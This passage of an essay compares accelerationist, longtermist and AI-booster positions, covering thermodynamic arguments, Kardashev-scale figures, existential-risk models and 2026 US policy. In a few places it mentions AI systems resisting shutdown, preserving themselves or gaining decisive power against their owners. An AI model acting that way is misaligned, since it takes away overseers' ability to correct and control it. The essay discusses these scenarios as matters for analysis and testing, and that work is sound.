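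In 2013 England applied this to things that copy themselves. If copies form at a rate g and fall apart at a rate δ, each act of copying must produce at least k × ln(g/δ) of entropy. When g is a million times δ, the minimum is about 14k. Fast-growing, durable organisms must therefore give off energy. But the formula sets only a minimum, and wasting more energy does not make an organism reproduce faster.

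England later proposed *dissipative adaptation*. When an outside source such as light or vibration drives matter, the matter may settle into arrangements that absorbed and gave off a lot of energy as they formed, because those changes are hard to reverse. Whether this happens also depends on how stable each arrangement is and how easily the matter can reach it. Verdon and Bayeslord drop these conditions when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The exponential in Crooks's formula compares a process with its reverse, so it does not rank different futures. Sunlight has supplied energy to the Moon's surface for more than four billion years without producing life.

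The steps from life to intelligence have a similar weakness. Natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants, and sometimes the best way to do that is to use less energy. Many cave fish, for instance, have lost eyes that took a lot of energy to maintain. Organisms also don't need brains to capture energy on a huge scale. Plants and algae store roughly 100 trillion watts of sunlight, about five times the power that civilization uses. Verdon can reply that intelligent beings can build power stations and leave the planet, while plants cannot. That forecast is reasonable, but it rests on knowledge of technology, and England's theory adds little to it.

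Calling capitalism a form of intelligence is a useful analogy, since companies learn what works from their profits and losses. But they learn to satisfy whoever can pay, which need not be good for civilization. For example, Verdon himself accuses Anthropic of building a dangerous, centralized AI that the market does not want, though investors and paying customers fund the company.

The case against central control relies partly on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates how fast natural selection raises average fitness to the variance in fitness among individuals. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies growing by 9% a year and half of companies growing by 11%. Average growth starts at 10% and rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year, as the faster companies make up more of the economy. If the rates are 0% and 20%, the average also starts at 10% but rises by about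 one percentage point a year.

This is a reasonable argument for letting people experiment, but it assumes that a failed experiment does not destroy everyone else. The physicist Stephen Hsu raised this problem in his interview with Verdon for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (July 2026). Hsu suggested that AI risk advocates would take as much variety as they could get once they had made the worst outcomes very unlikely. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs come from the same extremes. He compared civilization to an investor who grows rich by taking calculated risks. But unlike a bankrupt investor, an extinct species cannot start again. If each year carries a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving a century is only about 37%, however much civilization gains in the meantime.

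### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics were correct, it would describe only what tends to happen. David Hume observed in 1739 that writers often move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Verdon and Bayeslord make this move when they urge people to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied beneath the notes with a story in which a doctor could treat a woman's cancer but declines, explaining at length how the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger living things. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that doesn't justify letting her die.

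Using up free energy is also a poor measure of progress. A forest fire can release in a day the energy that trees took decades to store. Verdon now puts more weight on persistence. He told Hsu that he wants to maximize "the coherence time of civilization", meaning roughly how long it can maintain itself. This is a different and more attractive goal than using energy, and it can favor caution, because slower growth helps civilization last if it greatly lowers the chance of extinction.

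Verdon also criticizes effective altruists, many of whom, he says, want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He argues that these feelings are only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive and pass on its genes or ideas, and that it would be better to pursue survival directly and measure progress in physical units. In his view, suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. But explaining why pain evolved does not show that it is unimportant. Dentists, for example, give anesthetics even when the pain would not affect how long a patient lives.

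The best defense of e/acc drops the claim that physics sets people's goals and treats Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" as conditional advice. Anyone who wants their children, ideas or country to have a future should adapt quickly, because those who do will outcompete those who don't. This version avoids Hume's problem of deriving values from facts, since most people already want such a future. AI risk advocates want it too, but they think racing to build superintelligence is the most likely way to lose it, and thermodynamics cannot settle that disagreement.

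### Whether an inevitable process needs advocates

Marxists faced a similar difficulty in the 1890s. The German jurist Rudolf Stammler objected that nobody founds a party to bring about a lunar eclipse, so a party for an inevitable revolution made no sense. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human action plays no part in causing an eclipse but is one of the causes of a revolution.

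Verdon can give the same answer, because AI progress consists of things that people do. In the interview he called progress "inevitable" but also said the world is "way more steerable than you think". These remarks are compatible if people cannot choose the outcome but can affect how quickly it arrives and how much suffering occurs on the way. He argues something similar, that people cannot stop progress but can avoid harming themselves through their own mistakes.

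However, this answer weakens the case against a pause. If ten years of delay could ruin the future, the good outcome was never inevitable. If growth would resume afterwards, the main loss would be ten years of benefits, which might be worth accepting for a lower risk of extinction. Verdon's stronger objection is political. He thinks a pause would require a world government with control over every computer, and that people who gained such power would not give it back. He may be right about that danger, but this argument is about human institutions and does not depend on the physics.

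### Verdon's position in 2026

Verdon described himself to Manifold as "Landian" in one respect, his belief that capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. He now differs widely from Land in most other respects. Land insisted in *Meltdown* that the future was "not remotely a question of hope", whereas Verdon tells young people to be optimistic and to look for the work that would most help civilization grow. He wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which AI helps people live longer and become more intelligent, some people change their genes or merge with machines, and other machines develop independently.

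He also doubts that AI will improve itself overnight. He says AI risk advocates who expected this overlooked the thermodynamic limits on computation. He thinks AI that runs on today's graphics processors will level off for a while because there are only so many nuclear reactors to power them. New kinds of computer, including the ones his company is developing, would then start another period of growth. The process he describes is more gradual than the one Yudkowsky fears.

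Verdon most fears a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. He thinks whoever was ahead could predict and manipulate everyone else, leaving democracy "a pure illusion". To prevent this, he supports open-source AI and a right to own AI computing power, modeled on the American right to bear arms. He used to favor complete decentralization but now wants a balance, with a few broad decisions made at the top, as when the Federal Reserve sets monetary policy. He accepts that some AI regulation may eventually make sense, but for now he thinks "no regulation is best".

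Verdon admitted that his Beff Jezos persona was partly tactical. He said that social media rewards extreme opinions, so he took the position opposite the prevailing one to shift the debate, even where his own views were more moderate. His early posts are therefore good evidence of what e/acc stood for but less reliable evidence of what he believed.

### The charge of hyperstition

Land coined the word *hyperstition* in 1995 for an idea that helps make itself real. A rumor that a bank will fail can do this if frightened customers withdraw their money and the bank collapses. Verdon uses the word against AI risk advocates, arguing that people obsessed with AI catastrophe make it more likely.

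He suggests several ways this could happen. Researchers who fear a deadly virus may create one to study it, and it may then escape. Today's AI systems have little interest in preserving themselves, he says, but if that changes, people who threaten to bomb data centers could provoke the conflict they fear. He also thinks the early warnings helped create the AI industry, because company founders heard that human-level AI would be immensely powerful and decided to build it.

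The last example has the best support. Yudkowsky's organization began with the aim of accelerating AI, and one of Verdon's interviewers recalled that Altman has given Yudkowsky some credit for the industry's progress. Training data may be another route, since it includes many stories about AI turning on people. Researchers can test this by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes such stories, then comparing how they behave.

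But a warning can also prevent what it predicts. Programmers spent years repairing old software because experts had warned that it would fail on January 1, 2000, and few serious failures followed. Verdon compared AI risk advocates to a person who cannot bear the uncertainty of whether a water bottle at the edge of a table will fall and soak the cameras, but most people would prevent the spill by moving the bottle. His charge also conflicts with his earlier estimate that an AI catastrophe has a "zero or near zero probability", since talk of doom could hardly make doom a serious danger if AI were almost incapable of causing it.

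## Does the future of the cosmos depend on this century?

Verdon wants to speed up growth and hopes civilization will spread among the stars. Many of the longtermists who want to slow AI down share that hope. Both think present choices could affect how much of the universe ever contains intelligent life. They disagree about what would make such a future good, and some longtermists doubt that this century is as important as it seems.

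### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised his scale in 1964, while estimating how powerful a radio transmitter an alien civilization could build. His Type I civilization used about as much power as humanity did then, 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II commanded the output of its star, and Type III the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses this version of Sagan's formula:

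K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the civilization's power use in watts. The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules, or about 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.28, so K is 0.73.

Each 0.1 on the scale is a tenfold increase in power, so humanity still uses far less power than a Type I civilization would, even though it is almost three-quarters of the way there on the scale. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year in the industrial era, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). The table shows what would happen if that rate continued.

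| Type | Power | Roughly equivalent to | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10¹⁶ W | 6% of the sunlight that reaches Earth | 530 | 320 |
| II | 10²⁶ W | A quarter of the Sun's output | 5 trillion | 1,500 |
| III | 10³⁶ W | The output of 2.6 billion Suns | 5 × 10²² | 2,600 |

A Type II civilization would have to surround much of the Sun with solar collectors, and a Type III civilization would have to do the same to billions of stars. The last date in the table is impossible, because there are far fewer than 2.6 billion stars within 2,600 light-years of Earth and nothing travels faster than light. Growth at today's rate therefore cannot last 3,000 years.

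The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* records a December 2023 interview in which Fridman read out four goals from an e/acc blog post. The first is to increase the energy humanity can harness ("climb the Kardashev gradient"), at first through nuclear fission. The others are to promote population and economic growth, create AGI, and develop transport to other planets and stars. The post treats the goals as interdependent. For example, more energy can run more AI, and better AI can help design reactors and spacecraft.

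Verdon defined Type I as producing as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 9,000 times today's use. Fission could not supply this much on Earth's surface, because nearly all the energy would end up as heat and warm the planet by more than 50°C. Even reaching Sagan's lower threshold this way would add about 5°C. Long before reaching Verdon's Type I, a growing civilization would have to rely on sunlight that Earth already absorbs or move much of its industry into space.

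Besides e/acc's thermodynamic premise, Verdon gave Fridman a practical reason to climb the Kardashev scale. He said a more capable civilization could better withstand threats, including a hostile AI or visitors from another planet. He also speculated that a civilization beyond Type III might engineer black holes to send information into new universes, leaving a legacy that outlasts this one.

But K is a poor measure of capability. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilization that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses it for sophisticated computation. Humanity now uses about five times as much power as Kardashev estimated in 1964, but this increase raised K by only 0.07. According to Gurses, engineers have cut the energy needed for a single logic operation by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950. K hardly reflects this gain in efficiency, which made modern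 AI possible.

Even some of e/acc's sympathizers reject energy use as an end in itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *where is this all heading* argues that what counts as useful work is "observer-dependent", meaning that someone has to want the work done. Its writer feels a philosophical affinity with e/acc and, partly for that reason, takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

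### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

Longtermists usually want to fill the universe with lives worth living. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by waiting to begin. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and reasoned as follows:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds.
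3. All the stars together could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom made a second estimate using biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a mind. Ten billion humans around each star would make 10²³ in total. Each second of delay would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

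Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though the claim that a one-second delay is worse than every disaster in history seems to support e/acc. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time. Suppose settlers could use the supercluster for a billion years. Raising humanity's chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of settlement, so it would be worth waiting up to 10 million years for that improvement. Bostrom condensed this into the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

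The argument requires people to care about the distant future almost as much as the near future. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold if people discounted the future somewhat, but it does not hold if they discount it much. If someone values each year 1% less than the year before, waiting one year loses about 1% of the future's total value, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify a delay of only about a year. Most moral philosophers reject this discounting, since a death is no less bad for happening further in the future.

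The argument also counts it as a loss when a happy person never comes to exist, although nobody exists to suffer that loss. Bostrom acknowledged that people who consider only those who already exist, or will exist anyway, have much more reason to care about speed.

Bostrom's calculation shows that delaying AI is worthwhile if the delay makes survival more likely, but it doesn't show that a delay would do so. Verdon thinks a pause would lead to stagnation and tyranny, which could make survival less likely, so he could accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still oppose a pause.

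Toby Ord developed the case for safety in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He argued that humanity's first task is to reduce that risk and keep it low. People could then take their time deciding what sort of future they want before building it.

William MacAskill argued for a larger civilization in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage that Torres quotes in Truthdig, he wrote that if people are well off enough, a civilization "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". He concluded that there is a moral case for settling space. He also worried that a shrinking population would produce fewer researchers, and suggested that AGI could take their place.

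### Shared hopes and different measures

MacAskill's proposals closely resemble e/acc's four goals. Both include a larger population, continued economic growth, AGI and settlements beyond Earth. MacAskill and e/acc also expect many future minds to be digital. All the people in Bostrom's larger estimate are simulated, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says intelligence will have to move to "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars.

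The two groups could work together for a long time without noticing that they measure success differently. A civilization needs energy to support people or simulated minds, so more energy usually makes more welfare possible. Torres makes this point too. But the measures give different answers in some cases:

- **Efficiency.** Two civilizations use the same power, but one runs a thousand times as many happy minds with it. The Kardashev scale ranks them equally, while Bostrom's argument makes the second far better.
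- **Misery.** A galaxy full of brilliant minds that suffer constantly would rank high on energy and intelligence. A longtermist who cares about welfare would think it worse than an empty one.
- **Consciousness.** If machines that feel nothing took over the galaxy, it could still be Type III. Most longtermists would regard this as an enormous loss.

Verdon would also regret the loss of consciousness, but he and Bayeslord argue in the notes that nobody needs to worry about it. They think "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. They offer no evidence for this. If feeling takes resources and a machine can do everything a conscious mind does without it, competition might favor the machine.

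The groups also have different reasons for seeing the present as crucial. Bostrom and Ord think avoiding an irreversible mistake matters most. Verdon told Fridman that imagining an alien threat is useful because it creates "a sense of urgency" about technology. Starting early matters far less to someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic, because a delay of a thousand years is a tiny fraction of a billion years.

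### The hinge of history

The idea that the present is uniquely important has a respectable history in philosophy. In 1984, the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." By 2015 he thought this period might be the most critical in the history of the universe, because humans might be the only intelligent beings in it.

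Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar claim about AI in his 2021 blog series "The Most Important Century". He argued that AI might automate scientific and technological research, which would bring a radically unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine. He estimated that there was about a two-thirds chance of AI this transformative by 2100.

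MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, distinguished two reasons for thinking that the future depends on this century. The *time of perils* view, which he traced to Sagan, is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom or the distant colonies that would make it safe. The *value lock-in* view, which he associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that a superintelligence will soon let somebody's values, or its own, control the rest of history.

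Although MacAskill is a leading longtermist, he thought the hinge claim was probably false. He wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities to do good are exceptional. He therefore called a time *influential* if a given amount spent directly would do a lot of expected good.

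His first objection uses a *prior*, the probability someone should assign to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Suppose a trillion trillion people will live in the future. Without other evidence, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. MacAskill compared this to dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled deck. Even with only 100 trillion people, the chance is one in 100 million.

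Evidence can overcome a low prior, but to raise a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, the evidence must be about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that a typical experiment with a statistically significant result gives a factor of about three. The arguments for the hinge of history were informal and mostly about events that had not happened yet.

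He also found the conclusion "fishy". If someone deals a whole deck in perfect order, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Others have made that mistake before. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

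His second objection was that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral beliefs that now seem badly wrong. That person would have done better to pass money on to people today. If knowledge keeps improving, people today should likewise pass money on to their successors.

### Replies to MacAskill

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had addressed a different claim from Parfit's. In MacAskill's version, people today are among the most influential in a civilization that *will* reach the stars. If that were known to be true, nobody would need to worry about extinction this century. But Parfit thought the present mattered because humanity might not survive it.

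If survival is uncertain, the prior is much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last. If they are, about one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives an overall prior of at least one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. Mogensen works out the chance for each possible population and then averages the chances, which avoids the mistake of dividing by the average future population.

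This reply supports the time of perils view more than the value lock-in view, because almost all of the higher prior comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon. The prior that this generation will set the values of a civilization that lasts for billions of years is still close to MacAskill's.

Mogensen also doubted that influence has grown steadily. People can affect later generations but not earlier ones, so one might expect the earliest generations to have the most influence. MacAskill avoids this result by excluding investment, which includes time spent persuading others to become altruists. Yet he seems to count efforts to change a society's values as direct spending. Without a clear line between investment and direct spending, nobody can say whether the people of 1600 had less influence or exercised it through their descendants.

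Karnofsky answered the charge of fishiness by arguing that every plausible view of the future makes the present look strange. Even if humanity takes 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, people today live very early in a history that could last billions of years. The growth figures above support him, because energy use cannot grow by 2% a year for even 3,000 years. Anyone living through such growth is therefore in an unusual period, whatever their biases.

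MacAskill agrees that the present is unusual in several ways, but replies that humanity's early place in history, life on a single planet and rapid growth would make any of the next few centuries about as influential as this one. Singling out this century requires showing that a decisive event will happen in it. AI is the leading candidate, and there is more evidence about it now than in 2020. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes an important transition this century more likely. It provides very little evidence about whether anyone's values would then last forever, which the strong form of the premise requires.

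### Why a dangerous world can be worth less to save

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that believing extinction is likely weakens the case that preventing it is astronomically valuable. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, it probably won't last long, so there is less future to save.

His starting point is a simple model by Ord and the researcher Tom Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then:

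V = v × (1 − r) / r

With Ord's risk of one in six, V is 5v, or five centuries' worth of value. If people eliminate this century's risk but leave later risks as they were, V rises to 6v. If the risk is one in a thousand, eliminating it for this century raises V from 999v to 1,000v. In both cases, the gain is one century's worth of value. Eliminating a higher risk removes more danger, but the future it protects is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

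Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains less value if the risk in every century is higher. It gains half a century's worth of value if the risk is 2% per century, but only 6% of a century's worth if the risk is one in six.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The next table is based on a one-in-six risk this century and a constant risk in each later century.

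| Risk in each later century | Value of eliminating this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 century |
| 1 in 100 | 17 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 centuries |

The danger also has to pass quickly. If the one-in-six risk lasts for ten centuries before falling to one in 10,000, the gain in the last row shrinks to about 320 centuries, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

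Pessimists who want to use Bostrom's enormous numbers therefore need the time of perils view, on which risk will soon fall very far. Thorstad thinks arguments for this view are too weak if they do not appeal to AI. In his 2015 talk, for example, Parfit suggested that colonies on other planets would make humanity safer. Colonies would help against an asteroid, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. An aligned superintelligence might do better by preventing wars, engineered diseases and dangerous rival AIs, but it could do so permanently only if it had something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The cosmic case for reducing risk thus depends heavily on the premise that intelligence confers decisive power.

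The simple model leaves out important possibilities, such as that future centuries might be more valuable than this one or that a good policy might lower risk permanently. Halving the one-in-six risk for all time would raise V from 5v to 11v, whereas halving it for one century would add only 0.5v. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to cover growth in value, changing risks and how long an intervention's effects last. These additions can restore very large values, but each assumption needs its own defense.

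### Fearing AI without longtermism

Many people who fear AI do not rely on these arguments, because extinction would kill everyone alive today. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Hinton and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention future generations or space. Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that talking about the long term could be a distraction when the danger might arrive within readers' lifetimes.

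The world has more than eight billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths, which is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a similar answer. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that price, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth over $3 trillion for the population of the United States alone.

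Longtermism makes a practical difference when the reduction in risk is tiny. A project that lowers the risk by one in a billion would save about eight people alive today on average, so a government might reasonably spend its money on hospitals instead. On Bostrom's lower estimate, the same project would be worth at least 100 trillion future lives.

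## Which AI boosters reject these premises?

People can want AI soon without caring about distant galaxies or believing in superintelligence. Many investors, executives and officials want better medicine, faster economic growth or an advantage over China, and some of them think runaway AI is a fantasy. But these skeptics reject different parts of the idea, and Marc Andreessen, one of the best known, accepts more of it than he seems to.

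### Andreessen's case that AI is a tool

In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Andreessen argues that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He expects AI to give everyone more intelligence, and writes that it will let people take on new challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Marc Andreessen gives three reasons not to fear that AI will kill everyone. The first is that AI is a computer program, which people build, own and control. The second is that AI has no motives, because it never went through the struggle for survival that gave animals theirs. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that he therefore considers the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. The third is that risk advocates offer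 no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near.

Another venture capital firm, Point Nine, objected to the argument about motives. Its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* quotes Andreessen's line that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because it is not alive, and calls it a remarkable compression of questionable assumptions, including that only living things can pursue goals. A chess program isn't alive and feels no desire to win, but a player who ignores its threats will still lose. The case made by AI risk advocates requires AI to have goals only in this sense.

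Andreessen's complaint that the argument can't be tested is partly fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict neither the date nor the method of the catastrophe. However, researchers can test some steps in their argument, such as whether models resist shutdown or speed up AI research. Andreessen's own forecast, that people will always control AI, is just as hard to confirm in advance.

### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

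Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) sounded much more like an accelerationist. He says he believes in accelerationism and credits Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine". He predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He names Land and Kurzweil among his patron saints. He believes there has been a 60-year campaign against technology under various names, and he lists "existential risk" first among them.

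Andreessen's spiral depends on people at every stage. More smart people join the world economy, they work with machines in companies and networks, and AI then makes both people and machines more capable. Land described humanity as a drag on the process, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us".

His main economic reason for expecting people to keep their place is *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains from trade. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make half a repair. In the time each takes to make one repair, the AI could write ten reports and the person only two. If one repair trades for five reports, both gain when the person makes repairs and trades them for reports the AI writes.

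The theory does not guarantee a living wage, though. If people can run more copies of the AI cheaply, the price of a repair may fall below what a human repairer needs to live on. The theory also assumes that the stronger party will trade with the weaker one rather than take what it wants.

Andreessen's hopes for growth resemble Verdon's. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then 1,000 times more. If everyone alive today used 1,000 times as much energy as the average American, humanity would use about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, seven times Sagan's threshold for a Type I civilization. Andreessen thinks Earth could easily hold 50 billion people, and he wants humanity to settle other planets. Yet he says he believes in neither Utopia nor Apocalypse, and that change "only happens on the margin".

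Andreessen holds weaker forms of several of the shared premises. He thinks greater intelligence brings great power, but to the people and countries that own the AI. He believes in accelerating feedback, but thinks it has been running through the whole economy for centuries. He hopes for a future in space but doesn't argue that this century will decide it. Neither essay explains whether scaling today's methods would produce AGI. He most clearly rejects the idea that an AI could pursue its own goals against its owners, which is AI risk advocates' main fear.

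Andreessen does not seem to have changed his mind. On January 1, 2026, his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders discuss the manifesto.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun has a more technical argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on deep learning, and he ran AI research at Meta for years. He expects machines to surpass people in every domain eventually, but he denies that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

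One of his arguments compares the data available to a child and a model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two million bytes per second, the child has received this much visual data:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A large language model trains on a similar number of bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that children learn how the world works mostly by seeing and acting, and that text cannot replace this experience. But a byte of video usually contains much less useful information than a byte of text, because most of each frame repeats the one before. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, so the amount of visual data cannot be decisive.

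Another argument concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun argued in 2023 that language models were doomed because the longer an answer is, the less likely it is to be correct. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a one-in-20,000 chance. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but a model that checks its work can correct them. If it corrects 99% of them, the error rate falls to 0.001% per token, and the 10,000-token answer has a 90% chance of being correct.

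LeCun wants to build AI around a *world model*, which learns to predict the results of the AI's actions. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he proposed that the AI would use this model to compare several possible actions and choose the one that best meets its objectives. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to develop this approach at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He therefore has a financial interest in the failure of the language-model approach, just as the companies pursuing it have a financial interest in its success.

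LeCun's proposed machines would have goals, so he cannot use Andreessen's argument that software has none. He argues, like Pinker, that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced that wish to the evolution of social animals and argued that engineers need not build it into machines. He told Time in 2024 that people could use smarter, well-behaved AI systems to defeat a dangerous one, much as they use the police. The main remaining objection to his position is instrumental convergence.

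LeCun also expects gradual progress. In a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said human-level AI would take at least a decade and would not arrive as a single event. A year later he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that scaling language models would never produce human-level AI. In December 2025 he rejected the concept of general intelligence, arguing that human minds are specialized too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A mind can learn a very wide range of things without being good at everything.

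### Officials and executives

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading companies kept overtaking one another and their models were developing different strengths, whereas a model that had begun improving itself rapidly would have left the others behind. He added that people still had to give the models goals and check their work.

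Sacks described the present accurately, but his test could not rule out an intelligence explosion. Several companies might speed up together, especially if they hire one another's staff and use similar chips. Even a growing lead would look small at first. If one company is three months ahead and AI improves by 10% in that time, its best model is 10% better. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the company keeps its three-month lead, the gap grows to about 160%.

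Sacks still thought AI would affect the balance of power among countries. He and two other officials signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and promises the winner "a new era of human flourishing". Andreessen's fear of Chinese dominance rests on a similar belief. Both men expect AI to give power to whoever controls it, and do not expect it to take that power for itself.

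Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, partly supports one of the shared premises. At a trade show in January 2025, he described pretraining, later training and more computation for each answer as three ways to scale AI. A year later, on the podcast No Priors, he said no researcher had any reasonable ability to create a "God AI" that understood everything supremely well. He thought such a system might arrive someday, on a "biblical" timescale, and complained that talk of doom discouraged investment that could make AI safer.

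In March 2026 Huang told Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Fridman had suggested counting an AI as AGI if it could start and run a billion-dollar company, and Huang thought one might briefly manage it. But he said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. He can therefore say that AGI exists while denying that anything close to superintelligence does.

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at LeCun's former employer, Meta, disagrees. He finds it "hard to imagine" people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

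### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the change to letters, websites, reports and most other new documents. Trump had proposed the change at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

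The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley's guide, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The deadline is November 28, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

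Trump's order thus applies a word for vastly superhuman AI to existing software, which it praises because it can "amplify human ingenuity". The definition also assumes, as Andreessen does, that people choose a system's objectives. The government has adopted the word without adopting any of the four premises.

Some opponents of AI risk advocates have done the same. *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* (Welborn, 2026) reposts part of an October essay by Jordan Schachtel, who calls the technology SI throughout. Schachtel dismisses rogue AI as unproven theory, but he thinks people should test and monitor AI, and even restrict it when engineers are not confident in their controls. This is close to what many AI risk advocates want.

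The new term makes the policy debate harder to follow. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which would include spam filters as the order uses the word. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the new term for language models that reach or come close to real superintelligence. Giella also reports that on December 4 Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", without explaining what he meant.

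### Who holds which premise

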